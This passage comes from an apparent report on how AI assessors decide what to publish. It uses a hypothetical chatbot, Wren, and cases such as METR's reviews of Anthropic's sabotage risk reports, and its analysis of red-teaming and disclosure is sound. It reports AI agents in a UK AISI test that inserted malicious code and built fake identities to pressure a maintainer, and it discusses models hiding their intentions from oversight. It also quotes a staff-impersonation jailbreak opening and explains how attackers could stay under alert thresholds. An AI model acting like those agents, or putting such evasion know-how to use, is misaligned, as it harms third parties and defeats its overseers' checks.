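The 1% bound also depends on how Northgate ran the test. If it wrote 30 requests and reworded each one ten times, Wren might treat all ten versions alike. In the worst case, Northgate would have only 30 independent trials and a bound of 9.5%. If its grader missed one failure in five, the bound for 300 independent trials would rise to about 1.2%. The requests also have to resemble the ones customers send. A summary that gives only the number of trials leaves out most of what readers need to interpret that number.

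After Claude models got onto the open internet in four hacking tests that were supposed to be simulations, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases and published the result. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but a search that finds only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they are weak evidence of how well the search would find other kinds of incident. Readers can make these criticisms only because Anthropic disclosed how it searched. It also said that its account did not cover a separate incident at Britain's AISI, which it planned to assess too.

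These bounds don't hold against someone looking for failures, because they describe the average over requests like the ones in the test, and an attacker chooses which requests to send. Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 gets past Wren's safeguards. A test with 300 randomly chosen phrasings has a 97% chance of missing every such phrasing. A program that tries 30,000 random phrasings has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The attacker can then reuse it and succeed almost every time, even though the failure rate for ordinary customers could remain at 1 in 10,000.

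Attackers can do better than random guessing because they can use partial answers to decide what to change next. For this kind of risk, how hard the testers searched matters more than the number of trials. "Three experienced testers spent two weeks trying to extract customer data, with unlimited messages, and failed" is a useful sentence, though it doesn't show whether a fourth tester or a third week would have succeeded.

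STREAM requires some of this. For full credit, a developer has to describe how rigorously it tried to get around its own safeguards, for example by giving the time spent, or explain why it didn't try. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the international network's guide to testing, doesn't address this problem because it excludes both red-teaming and the interpretation of results.

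### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. These reviews show what a summary can convey when much of the evidence is confidential.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute to a later catastrophe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low, but the review is more useful for stating precisely where METR disagreed.

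METR broke Anthropic's case into separate claims and judged the evidence and reasoning for each. It then listed 9 minor issues and 3 significant ones. It calls an issue "minor" if it is very unlikely to change the main conclusion, and "significant" if it creates real doubt about a particular claim but does not overturn the main conclusion. A "critical" issue would probably affect the main conclusion, and METR found none.

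METR's review also disclosed that an earlier draft had listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. Anthropic had since revised its report and answered some objections directly. Without the earlier numbers, readers might have thought Anthropic's report had few problems when METR first saw it.

One significant issue was whether Claude Opus 4 could hide its intentions. Anthropic argued that the model could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that the model might be able to act on a simple bad motive without written reasoning, especially if training had discouraged it from writing such thoughts down.

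One question on the checklist METR gave Anthropic was whether training had done so. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers. It did reveal that Anthropic first described this training pressure as negligible, then looked again when METR asked for details and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic then revised parts of its report.

METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had completed only one such interview when it published. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown. Disclosing these limits matters because readers who knew only that METR had "interviewed staff and reviewed internal data" would have imagined a much stronger check.

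Anthropic redacted some technical details from its own report and marked the redactions. METR thought this reasonable and identified the only redactions that affected its assessment. Anthropic also checked METR's review for confidential information before publication but changed nothing.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A shorter summary might have left out this reservation, and readers would not have learned that the conclusion rests partly on evidence that would not exist for an unreleased model.

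METR published reviews of two versions of the report, from 11 February and 3 March. Because Anthropic had revised the report, METR removed 2 significant issues and 6 minor ones from the second review. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the first review, because it covers the report as METR originally received it.

METR also began to note when private information from Anthropic had led it to withdraw an objection or lower its severity. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for incentives to seek power, and what it shared about the results persuaded METR to downgrade one issue from significant to minor. METR also disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that a basic human review of those had found nothing more worrying. Readers can therefore tell which judgements depend on evidence they can't see.

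Anthropic had more control over this review. It could veto publication, and after Anthropic's check, METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's. METR disclosed both facts and added that it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions.

In May, METR (2026) was more critical of a different Anthropic report, from February. It found that the section on AI that automates AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. In an updated review, METR (2026) noted that the report contained no specific redactions. That could easily reassure readers too much, because a company can leave out evidence without redacting anything. METR had seen non-public evidence that the report relied on, but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

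The assessments METR published in November begin with a statement about redactions. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. Because Anthropic redacted so much of the study of its research pace, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

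METR also published the uncertainty in its main estimate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before, but that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. A summary that gave only "twice as fast" would have hidden the possibility that progress had barely accelerated.

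Brinsa's complaint that "the public got the verdict without the evidence" is largely fair, since outsiders cannot recalculate the estimate. But they can at least see from the table and the ranges how much they are taking on trust.

Assessments of several companies need to make the same statements about each one. METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered four developers, opens with its assessment window, 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR then states that, except where noted, no company had redacted further information important to the report's conclusions.

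### AISI's account of its own incident

Assessors also have to report on themselves when their tests go wrong. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems on 28 July 2026, during a routine test of hacking ability. AI agents had been acting against real people and organisations without authorisation. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, reports that the agents, which came from Anthropic and OpenAI, had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and had created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it.

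AISI published its account and a technical report a week after the discovery. It disclosed that it had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters. Without those facts, readers might have assumed that the versions available to the public would behave the same way. The disclosure also exposed AISI to criticism, because AISI had chosen those conditions. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), AISI changed its testing procedures afterwards.

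MLex also reports that AISI was still examining the incident as both a cybersecurity and an alignment issue. This is worth disclosing in an early account because readers may otherwise assume the account is final.

These disclosures would not help anyone write malicious code or choose a victim. But AISI was reporting on a test it had run itself, so a second account would be useful. Anthropic's planned assessment of the same transcripts could provide one, although Anthropic has its own reason to blame the test conditions.

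### One finding written three ways

Northgate's finding about Wren and fraud shows how much depends on the wording. Of the 200 disguised requests, 58 used the same trick, and Wren answered 52 of those. It answered only 7 of the other 142. Northgate could report this in a way that nobody could check:

> Wren showed strong resistance to fraud requests overall, with room for improvement in some edge cases. Calder has taken steps to address these.

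This would be about as accurate if Wren had answered 3 requests as it is now that Wren has answered 59. It also commits Calder to nothing, because a single meeting would count as "steps". Northgate could instead tell readers everything:

> Wren answers fraud requests that begin with "Calder quality test, ticket" and any six-digit number. Its filter misclassifies them as messages from Calder's staff and skips the fraud check. This opening worked in 52 of 58 attempts.

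Any researcher could confirm this, or any fraudster use it, within a minute. Removing the quoted words would not be enough, because the explanation also reveals the filter's mistake. Even if Calder blocked that phrase, an attacker who knew about the mistake would try other ways to look like staff.

An adequate version keeps the numbers and leaves out both the wording and the cause:

> **We rate Finding 1 serious because an ordinary user could cause financial harm.** We tested Wren 4.1 from 5 to 23 October 2026 with all its normal filters on. It answered 59 of 200 disguised requests for help with fraud (29.5%; 95% confidence interval 24% to 36%). We wrote the requests ourselves, so this rate does not estimate how often real fraudsters succeed. One way of rewording a request, which requires no technical skill, worked in 52 of 58 attempts and caused 52 of the 59 failures. We have withheld the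 wording and the cause at Calder's request, and agree that publishing them would help fraudsters. Calder changed its filters on 9 November. We then sent 100 new requests that used variations of the same method, and Wren answered 4. We have not retested other disguises. Calder accepts these counts. It considers the method unlikely in practice, but gave us no usage data to support this. This finding applies to Wren 4.1 with the filters of 9 November. It expires when Calder changes either, and on 31 May 2027 at the latest.

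A bank could learn from this version that the weakness was easy to exploit, that the fix mostly works and that other disguises still need testing. It could also ask Calder for the usage data that Northgate never received. If Calder later advertises that Wren "passed independent fraud testing", a journalist can cite the 59 failures.

The adequate version is also several times as long as the vague one. After covering the details that apply to every finding, such as Northgate's access and Calder's power to edit, a four-page summary has room for perhaps eight findings of that length. Northgate could describe the serious findings in full and give only the number of others at each level of severity.

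## When published findings help attackers

Northgate published how often one trick beat Wren's fraud filter, but withheld the trick's wording and why it worked. To decide what to publish, it had to judge how much each detail would help a fraudster. People who design codes and software have argued over similar choices for more than a century, and some of their conclusions apply to AI better than others.

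### What an attacker could learn from a full report

Six kinds of content in a full report can help an attacker.

| Kind of detail | Example from a full report on Wren | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| That a weakness exists | Some disguised requests get past the fraud filter | A reason to keep looking |
| Where it lies | The filter mistakes some customers for Calder's staff | A much shorter search |
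| How to trigger it | The wording that worked | An attack that is ready to use |
| What the safeguards would notice | How many suspicious messages make staff review an account | A way to avoid getting caught |
| How the developer protects the weights | Which accounts and machines can reach the file | The start of a plan to steal the model |
| Dangerous knowledge in the test items | A technical question about a weapon, with the correct answer | Help that doesn't depend on Wren at all |

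The existence of a weakness is rarely news. Britain's AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that its testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. A fraudster therefore learns very little from reading that Wren has such a weakness too.

The location of a weakness is easier to give away by accident. Suppose Northgate published Wren's failure rate for each type of disguise: 2% for supposed novelists, 3% for supposed researchers and 90% for supposed staff. The table would contain no prompt wording, but a fraudster could see from it that posing as staff usually works. A score can have the same effect when the rubric is public. On Northgate's security criterion, a 0 means that Calder has no complete list of who can copy Wren's weights, so thieves who saw that score would learn that Calder is an easy target.

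### Codes, keys and repeated attacks

In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured a full description of it. Only the key, a short secret that users can easily change, should need protecting. Cryptographers still follow this principle by publishing their designs, inviting others to attack them, and trusting the ones that survive.

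Wren's filter learned from examples and has nothing like a key, so Calder can't restore its security by changing a short secret. Kerckhoffs's principle is still good advice for Calder, which shouldn't rely on the filter's workings staying secret. But the principle is about designing systems, and it doesn't imply that Northgate can publish a working attack without doing harm.

Programmers like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while a wartime slogan held that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, reconciles the two by asking separately how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. This gives four cases, here with examples from Wren:

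| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: a weakness that everyone already knows about | Open source: how often Wren failed, which a bank can act on |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the number of suspicious messages that triggers a review | Information sharing: the wording of the trick, which rivals need to test their own chatbots |

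In a mailing-list reply to Swire, *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, Byrden (2004) objected that supporters of disclosure have never wanted to reveal everything. This is a good reason to apply the model to one detail at a time, as the table does, rather than to a whole report.

Swire also argues that secrecy works best against a first attack and much less well when attackers can easily probe a defence and learn from each attempt. A public chatbot is easy to probe. At one message per second, an attacker can try 30,000 phrasings in just over eight hours, which would probably be enough to find one that works if one in 10,000 does. But if Calder's staff review any account after 20 suspicious messages, the same search would take about 1,500 accounts, so detecting the search protects Calder more than keeping the phrasing secret.

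That protection depends on attackers not knowing the limit. If Northgate published it, attackers could stop at 19 messages per account. Swire lists secret surveillance among the cases where secrecy may improve security. Alert limits are among the few details that an assessor has good reason to withhold indefinitely.

### What happened when software flaws became public

Secrecy also protects slow developers. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a software company that bears only part of the losses its flaws cause. Suppose a flaw in Calder's system, Wren, costs customers $10,000 a day, of which Calder refunds $2,000. Fixing it a day sooner would cost Calder $5,000 in overtime. Calder will wait, although customers would gain twice what the overtime costs.

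The threat of publication can make it worthwhile for Calder to pay for a fix. But publishing immediately would leave customers exposed while Calder worked on the fix. Arora and his co-authors concluded that the best policy generally lies between immediate publication and permanent secrecy, which supports setting disclosure deadlines.

Publication does seem to make companies act faster. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) found that disclosing a flaw multiplied the chance that a software company would release a patch at any given moment by nearly 2.5. For a company with a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any given day, that would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40. One likely reason is that a company's share price fell by about 0.6% on average when someone announced a flaw in its software, and by more if no patch was ready (Telang and Wattal, 2007).

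Attackers also react to disclosure. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied attacks on decoy computers and found that a patch for a previously secret flaw set off a spike in attacks, which then faded. A patch reveals what the company changed, so attackers can work backwards to the flaw. *Network Security*, by the economists Choi, Fershtman and Gandal, describes the resulting dilemma, in which an update protects only the customers who install it, while disclosure helps hackers attack the rest. In March 2017, for example, Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to hit hundreds of thousands of computers, many of which had never received the patch.

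*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* presents another model, in which announcing flaws along with updates can be the best policy only when hackers can easily search for unknown flaws. The likely reason is that keeping a flaw secret doesn't protect users from a hacker who would soon have found it anyway. If AI makes that search easier, it strengthens the case for disclosure, as long as users can get a fix.

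### Where AI differs from software

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against assuming that disclosure favours defenders in AI as it often does in software. To judge which side a disclosure helps more, they ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and can use it, and whether defenders can find a solution and spread it. Software defenders often benefit because someone can usually write a patch. Some misuse of AI can't be patched, because it exploits people or institutions that change slowly. For example, a bank has no quick way to stop its customers believing convincing fake messages.

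Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about research papers, but their questions also apply to assessments. The answers depend on what kind of weakness the assessor found and how the developer distributes the model.

A developer can often patch a weakness by replacing a filter, without retraining the model behind it. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that adding filters cut the success rate of a set of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. If the model is a hosted service, every customer gets the new filter at once, whereas WannaCry spread through computers that hadn't received an available patch.

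But a filter rarely closes a weakness completely. In *Rapid Response*, Peng and colleagues (2024) retrained a filter using one example of each type of attack. Success rates fell by a factor of more than 240 for similar attacks but only about 15 for less familiar variants. Even if a trick is published after such a fix, attackers may be able to get past the filter by varying it. If the weakness is in the model itself, such as a tendency to deceive users, the developer may have to retrain the model, which might not work.

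AI systems from different companies share weaknesses far more often than ordinary software does. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a competition in which people sent 1.8 million attacks to 22 AI agents. More than 60,000 succeeded, and successful attacks often worked on other models too. Northgate should therefore test Wren's trick on other companies' chatbots before publishing it, because Calder's fix would not protect those companies' customers.

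The risk of publishing a finding depends partly on whether the developer can recall the model. If Calder had released Wren's weights, anyone could keep the old version forever. When OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it warned that attackers could retrain them to stop refusing, and that it would be unable to add protections or revoke access. Some details are safer to publish about such models, because someone who can retrain a model to answer everything has little use for a wording that gets past its refusals. Evidence that a model can help build a weapon is riskier to publish, because attackers can use it to choose which model to download, and the developer can't withdraw a model once its weights are out.

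AI can often work out how to attack software from a published description of a flaw. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known flaws. It exploited 87% of them when it had the public description of each flaw, but only 7% without it.

Models have improved a great deal since then. *CyberGym* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can reproduce a software flaw from a short description and the program's code. In June 2025, the best agent reproduced about 12% of its 1,507 flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 83% for Claude Mythos Preview. Access to the strongest models still matters. OpenAI initially limited the most powerful cyber abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). But an assessor can't assume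 that attackers will lack such abilities for long.

These tests don't show how useful a hint about a chatbot would be, since attackers can't read the code of Wren's filter. Northgate could measure this by giving its draft summary to one group of testers and nothing to another, then asking both to break the unpatched version of Wren with help from the best AI model available. If the trick takes ten hours to find without the summary and nine with it, the summary helps attackers little. If a draft that includes the cause cuts the search to 20 minutes, the cause is exploit detail.

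Time is a practical measure because assessors already record it. AISI reported that its experts needed 10 minutes to find a general way past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to do the same for a model released six months later.

### Weighing accountability against harm

An assessor can combine these considerations in a simple rule. It should publish a detail when

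V > ΔP × H

where V is the detail's value for accountability, ΔP is how much publication raises the probability of harm, and H is the size of the harm.

Suppose a wave of fraud through Wren would cost its victims $2 million. Northgate estimates that publishing the wording of the trick before a fix would raise the probability of such a wave by 30 percentage points, publishing the cause by 20, and publishing the count of failures by 0.5. Northgate also assigns a dollar value to each detail's contribution to accountability, and values the wording more than the cause because researchers could use the wording to repeat the test.

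After Calder's fix, variations of the trick worked in 4 of 100 attempts, down from 52 of 58. If the added probability falls in proportion, it drops to about 4.5% of its earlier level.

| Detail | Value for accountability | Expected harm before the fix | Expected harm after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trick worked in 52 of 58 attempts | $50,000 | $10,000: publish | $450: publish |
| The cause | $30,000 | $400,000: withhold | $18,000: publish |
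| The wording | $40,000 | $600,000: withhold | $27,000: publish |

The fix reverses two of the three decisions, but the margin is small. Four successes in 100 attempts is consistent with a true rate of almost 10%. At that rate, the expected harm from publishing the wording would be about $66,000, and Northgate should keep withholding it. If a retest with about 600 requests had the same 4% success rate, it would support publication.

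Other facts could matter more than whether Calder has a fix. If the same wording also works on a rival's chatbot with similar customers, publication would put another $600,000 at risk until the rival fixes its chatbot too. If fraudsters are already sharing the wording, publication might add only one percentage point to the probability of harm. The expected harm would then be $20,000, and Northgate should publish even before Calder has a fix.

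The value of the accountability that a published finding provides and the harm it does by helping attackers are both hard to estimate. Accountability has no market price, and its value depends on what readers do with the information. The developer also has a motive to exaggerate the harm, and the assessor may overvalue a finding that will bring it attention.

Added probability is even harder to estimate, because it compares the future with publication to the future without it, and only one of them will happen. Nobody outside a criminal group knows what it has already discovered. Calder's logs might show whether anyone had used the trick, but Calder gave Northgate no usage data. Publication can also lower the probability of harm, for example if it prompts a bank to add its own checks, so ΔP has to be a net figure and can be negative.

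The rule does not work for extreme harms. If a test item could contribute to a $10 billion disaster and its publication is worth $40,000, Northgate should publish it only if doing so raises the probability of the disaster by less than 1 in 250,000. No assessor can estimate a probability that small with any confidence. The sensible course is to withhold such items and show in other ways that the test was sound.

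An assessor can publish a withheld detail later but can't take back a published one. This is a reason to wait when the arguments for and against publishing are close, but not to wait forever, since customers remain exposed to any weakness that the developer hasn't fixed.

Even rough numbers help people see what they disagree about. If Calder and Northgate both accept the $2 million figure but disagree about whether fraudsters already know the trick, they can look for evidence on that question instead of arguing about secrecy in general.

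### The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic withheld

In 2026, AI models began to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. Anthropic published some of these findings in full and withheld others. The findings came from the developer rather than an outside assessor, but an assessor would face the same choice about what to disclose.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, published in July, describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other targets a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in production, so publishing them put little at risk.

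Publication was also valuable because outsiders needed the details to check the work. As the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains, anyone can run the code for the HAWK attack against a weaker version of the scheme and see within hours whether it works. The AES result only speeds up an attack, which makes it much harder to check. Even a computer-checked proof needs experts to confirm that it proves the right statement.

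On 30 November, Anthropic published theoretical attacks on lattice cryptography, which several of the new quantum-resistant standards rely on. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the company had first shared the attacks with the US government and a group of outside cryptographers.

Two days later, three US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed other discoveries, which affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no immediate and widespread threat. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They added that their findings did not affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers.

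The two companies therefore disclosed that a weakness exists and ruled out some places where it might lie, but withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, which gave the public some indication of how seriously they took the problem.

The case for withholding the methods is strong. The new standards provide a fix, but nobody can install it for everyone at once. Matishak and Martin report that US agencies have until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. They also quote the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. No upgrade will protect the data they have already copied. The expected harm from publication will therefore fall over years, not overnight as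 it did with Calder's new filter.

The main concern is attacks by well-funded governments. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the AI companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Publishing a method would let any government with enough computing power try the same.

The companies and the government may not have needed to be so vague about severity. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) notes that neither had named the affected standards or explained whether the findings weaken them or break them completely. Without those details, people speculated, and some feared that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Before the joint statement, Geller (2026) had reported in *Cybersecurity experts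 urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

Naming the standards would have helped organisations decide which systems to replace first, but it would also have helped attackers decide where to direct their computing power. A rough statement of severity, such as whether an attack would still take a national government years, would have helped attackers much less and might have prevented some of the alarm. The published guidance gave people reason to guess at the standards anyway. The NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to remove several unapproved encryption methods, some of them widely used on websites, without saying that anyone had broken them.

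VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause the research, and that some intelligence officials feared China could steal it. The NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that disclosing a discovery carefully is different from slowing discovery down. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, especially when defenders need time to prepare. But she doesn't think anyone can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few companies, so a pause would not stop adversaries from making them. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

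Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her view because it suggests that others could too. It also means that secrecy will protect less as time passes. The fear of theft is a reasonable objection, since research that nobody has done can't be stolen, but it is an argument for better security at the companies as much as for a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

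Goldwasser's argument leaves one difficulty unresolved, because she attributes the strength of modern cryptography largely to decades of open research and independent review, and a withheld discovery gets neither. If Anthropic and OpenAI have overestimated or underestimated the weaknesses, the cryptographers best placed to notice may not have seen the work.

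## Withholding details by audience and by time

Outsiders can scrutinize a dangerous detail before it becomes public. Anthropic, for instance, showed its attacks on lattice cryptography to the US government and a group of cryptographers before publishing them. An assessor can likewise give different readers different versions of a finding, and can set a date for publishing a withheld detail. Both methods allow options between full publication and silence, but they also give developers new ways to hide bad news.

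### Who gets which version

Brundage and colleagues would add a lightly redacted version between the full report and the public summary, for the company's other employees and relevant government bodies. For Wren's fraud finding, Calder's board would see the exact wording of the trick, an engineer on another team might see only its cause, and the public would learn that the trick worked in 52 of 58 attempts.

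This leaves out the bank that is considering putting Wren on its website. The bank needs more detail than the public does, but it has no seat on Calder's board. Accountants have long written reports for such readers. A company that handles other firms' data can hire an accountant to examine its controls, such as the rules on who may open customer files. The accountant then writes a SOC 2 report, which KPMG describes as a detailed report for users, their auditors and other specified parties. A US Department of Labor comparison (2022) also lists business partners among the report's readers. A SOC 3 report is a shorter version for general distribution.

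SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports differ most in how much evidence they contain. A SOC 2 report includes the accountant's opinion and describes the tests and their results, according to the Journal of Accountancy. A SOC 3 report leaves out the tests and results. If Calder's promise to review complaints within 48 hours were one of the controls, readers of the SOC 2 report would learn that the accountant checked 300 complaints and found 39 late, while readers of the SOC 3 report would learn at most that the control had failed.

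Amazon and Google both publish SOC 3 reports for their cloud services and give customers the SOC 2 versions in confidence, so the arrangement can work on a large scale. It is harder to find out how accurate the SOC 2 reports are, because the customers who could compare them with their own experience have promised not to share them. The company being assessed also pays the accountant and chooses which subjects to include, apart from security, which is compulsory.

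Any one reader can also leak a confidential version. If Calder had 1,000 business customers and each had a 0.1% chance of leaking the report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Northgate could therefore give customers its test results and advice on protecting themselves, but withhold the wording of any attack that still works. The public should usually get the test results too, since they would seldom help an attacker. SOC 3 is therefore a poor model for a public summary.

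Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards, has a better rule for public versions. Each certified product has a "security target", a document that sets out what the product should protect against and what the evaluators examined. Common Criteria's *ST sanitising for publication* (2006) allows the public version to omit or paraphrase proprietary technical information but requires a minimum content. In practice, the public version normally keeps the threats and security requirements and shortens the explanation of how the product meets them. Paraphrase is also useful for AI findings, because readers learn far more from "a way of rewording requests that needs no technical skill" than from blacked-out text.

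Setting a minimum for what a published summary must contain can't make up for a mistake in the part that stays secret. In 2017, a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic announced that chips made by Infineon had been generating weak encryption keys since at least 2012. Some of the affected products had Common Criteria certificates, and about 750,000 Estonian identity cards contained the chips. Infineon had never published the code that generated the keys, so the researchers worked out the flaw from the keys. An AI developer's filters are just as hard to inspect from outside, and they change much more often than smart cards do.

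### Deadlines for fixing software

The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months. In October they announced that it existed and released a tool for checking whether a key was weak. They published the attack method two weeks later. This is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a weakness privately and publishes it after a fix or a deadline.

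Eight months is unusually long, because governments had to update or replace physical cards. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker does so in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the update. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has traditionally allowed 45 days.

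Project Zero reported in 2022 that vendors had fixed 351 of the 376 flaws it sent them under the 90-day rule between 2019 and 2021. The average time to fix a flaw fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. Nobody ran a comparison without deadlines, so other improvements may explain part of the drop, but it fits the evidence that disclosure makes companies release patches faster.

Fixed deadlines can also be needlessly rigid. In January 2015, Google published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. The next month, Google introduced a grace period of up to 14 days for makers about to release a patch. In 2025, it also began announcing, within about a week of each report, which product had a flaw and when the deadline would expire. Users then know that a fix is due, and the maker can't quietly ignore the report.

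An assessor could adopt the early notice and the grace period almost unchanged. Automatically publishing the technical details is harder to justify for AI, because fixes are often incomplete. At the deadline, an assessor could instead publish the cause in general terms and advise customers to switch off the affected feature, then decide separately whether to publish the wording of the attack.

### Publication if nobody fixes the problem

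US law uses the threat of publication to push audit firms to fix their quality control, meaning the firm-wide systems that should prevent bad audits. When the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a firm, it may criticise these systems. The PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) explains that the criticisms stay private permanently if the firm addresses them to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months. Otherwise the Board publishes them, unless the firm persuades the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to overturn the Board's decision. The PCAOB's *Remediation* page links to a list of firms that failed to satisfy the Board.

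The inspectors judge a repair by five tests, which would suit an AI developer's repairs quite well. Applied to Wren's fraud filter, they would be:

- **Change:** Has Calder done something different, or only described what it was doing before?
- **Relevance:** Does the repair deal with the filter mistaking customers for staff?
- **Design:** Is it broad enough to stop other ways of posing as staff?
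- **Implementation:** Was it running by the deadline?
- **Effectiveness:** Does it work on new test items?

In 2024, the Board ruled on firms' repairs for 101 inspection reports, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). The firm had satisfactorily addressed every criticism in about two thirds of them, but at least one remained in the rest. The Board is therefore willing to carry out its threat to publish unresolved criticisms, although these numbers don't show how many firms would have made the same repairs without it.

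The Board can make a satisfactory decision when a firm has acted in good faith and is "making reasonable progress", so some criticisms that stay private may describe problems that still exist. Aobdia (2019), in *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firms’ Quality Control System Deficiencies*, found evidence that failure to fix such deficiencies harms audit quality, which suggests that investors would find the information useful.

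Readers can wait years for withheld details. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues for Fourth Year* describes criticisms from 2021 inspections that the PCAOB published in February 2025. One criticism concerned Deloitte's checks on whether its staff had reported their financial holdings. In one year's checks, 20% of partners and principals had failed to report financial relationships. Inspectors had criticised the same area in each of the three previous years. Deloitte said it was investing in technology to identify conflicts in real time.

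At about the same time, the Board released criticisms of nine other firms from reports that were 27 to 35 months old. Firms have 12 months to make repairs, but the Board can take much longer to judge them. An AI system would probably have changed several times by then. An assessor should therefore set dates for both the repair and publication, and publish on schedule even if the parties are still arguing. It should also date each finding clearly. The PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* states that publication implies nothing about the merits of a firm's efforts after the 12 months.

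When firms can object in private, readers also can't tell whether the objections changed the published findings. The share of inspected Big Four audits with serious deficiencies fell from 26% in the 2023 inspections to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) argues that the last drop is implausibly large and may mean that regulators removed findings, though it acknowledges that this explanation is speculative. In a confidential process, firms have 30 days to challenge a draft report with the PCAOB and can then ask the SEC to review the final version before publication.

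Outsiders could have dismissed much of this suspicion if the Board had published the number of findings in each draft. METR published these counts in its 2025 review of Anthropic, though readers still had to trust METR's reasons for dropping some of the issues.

### A redaction from request to expiry

No common standard yet covers the whole life of a redaction in an AI assessment. These precedents and Brundage and colleagues' proposals suggest a procedure that Northgate and Calder could write into their contract:

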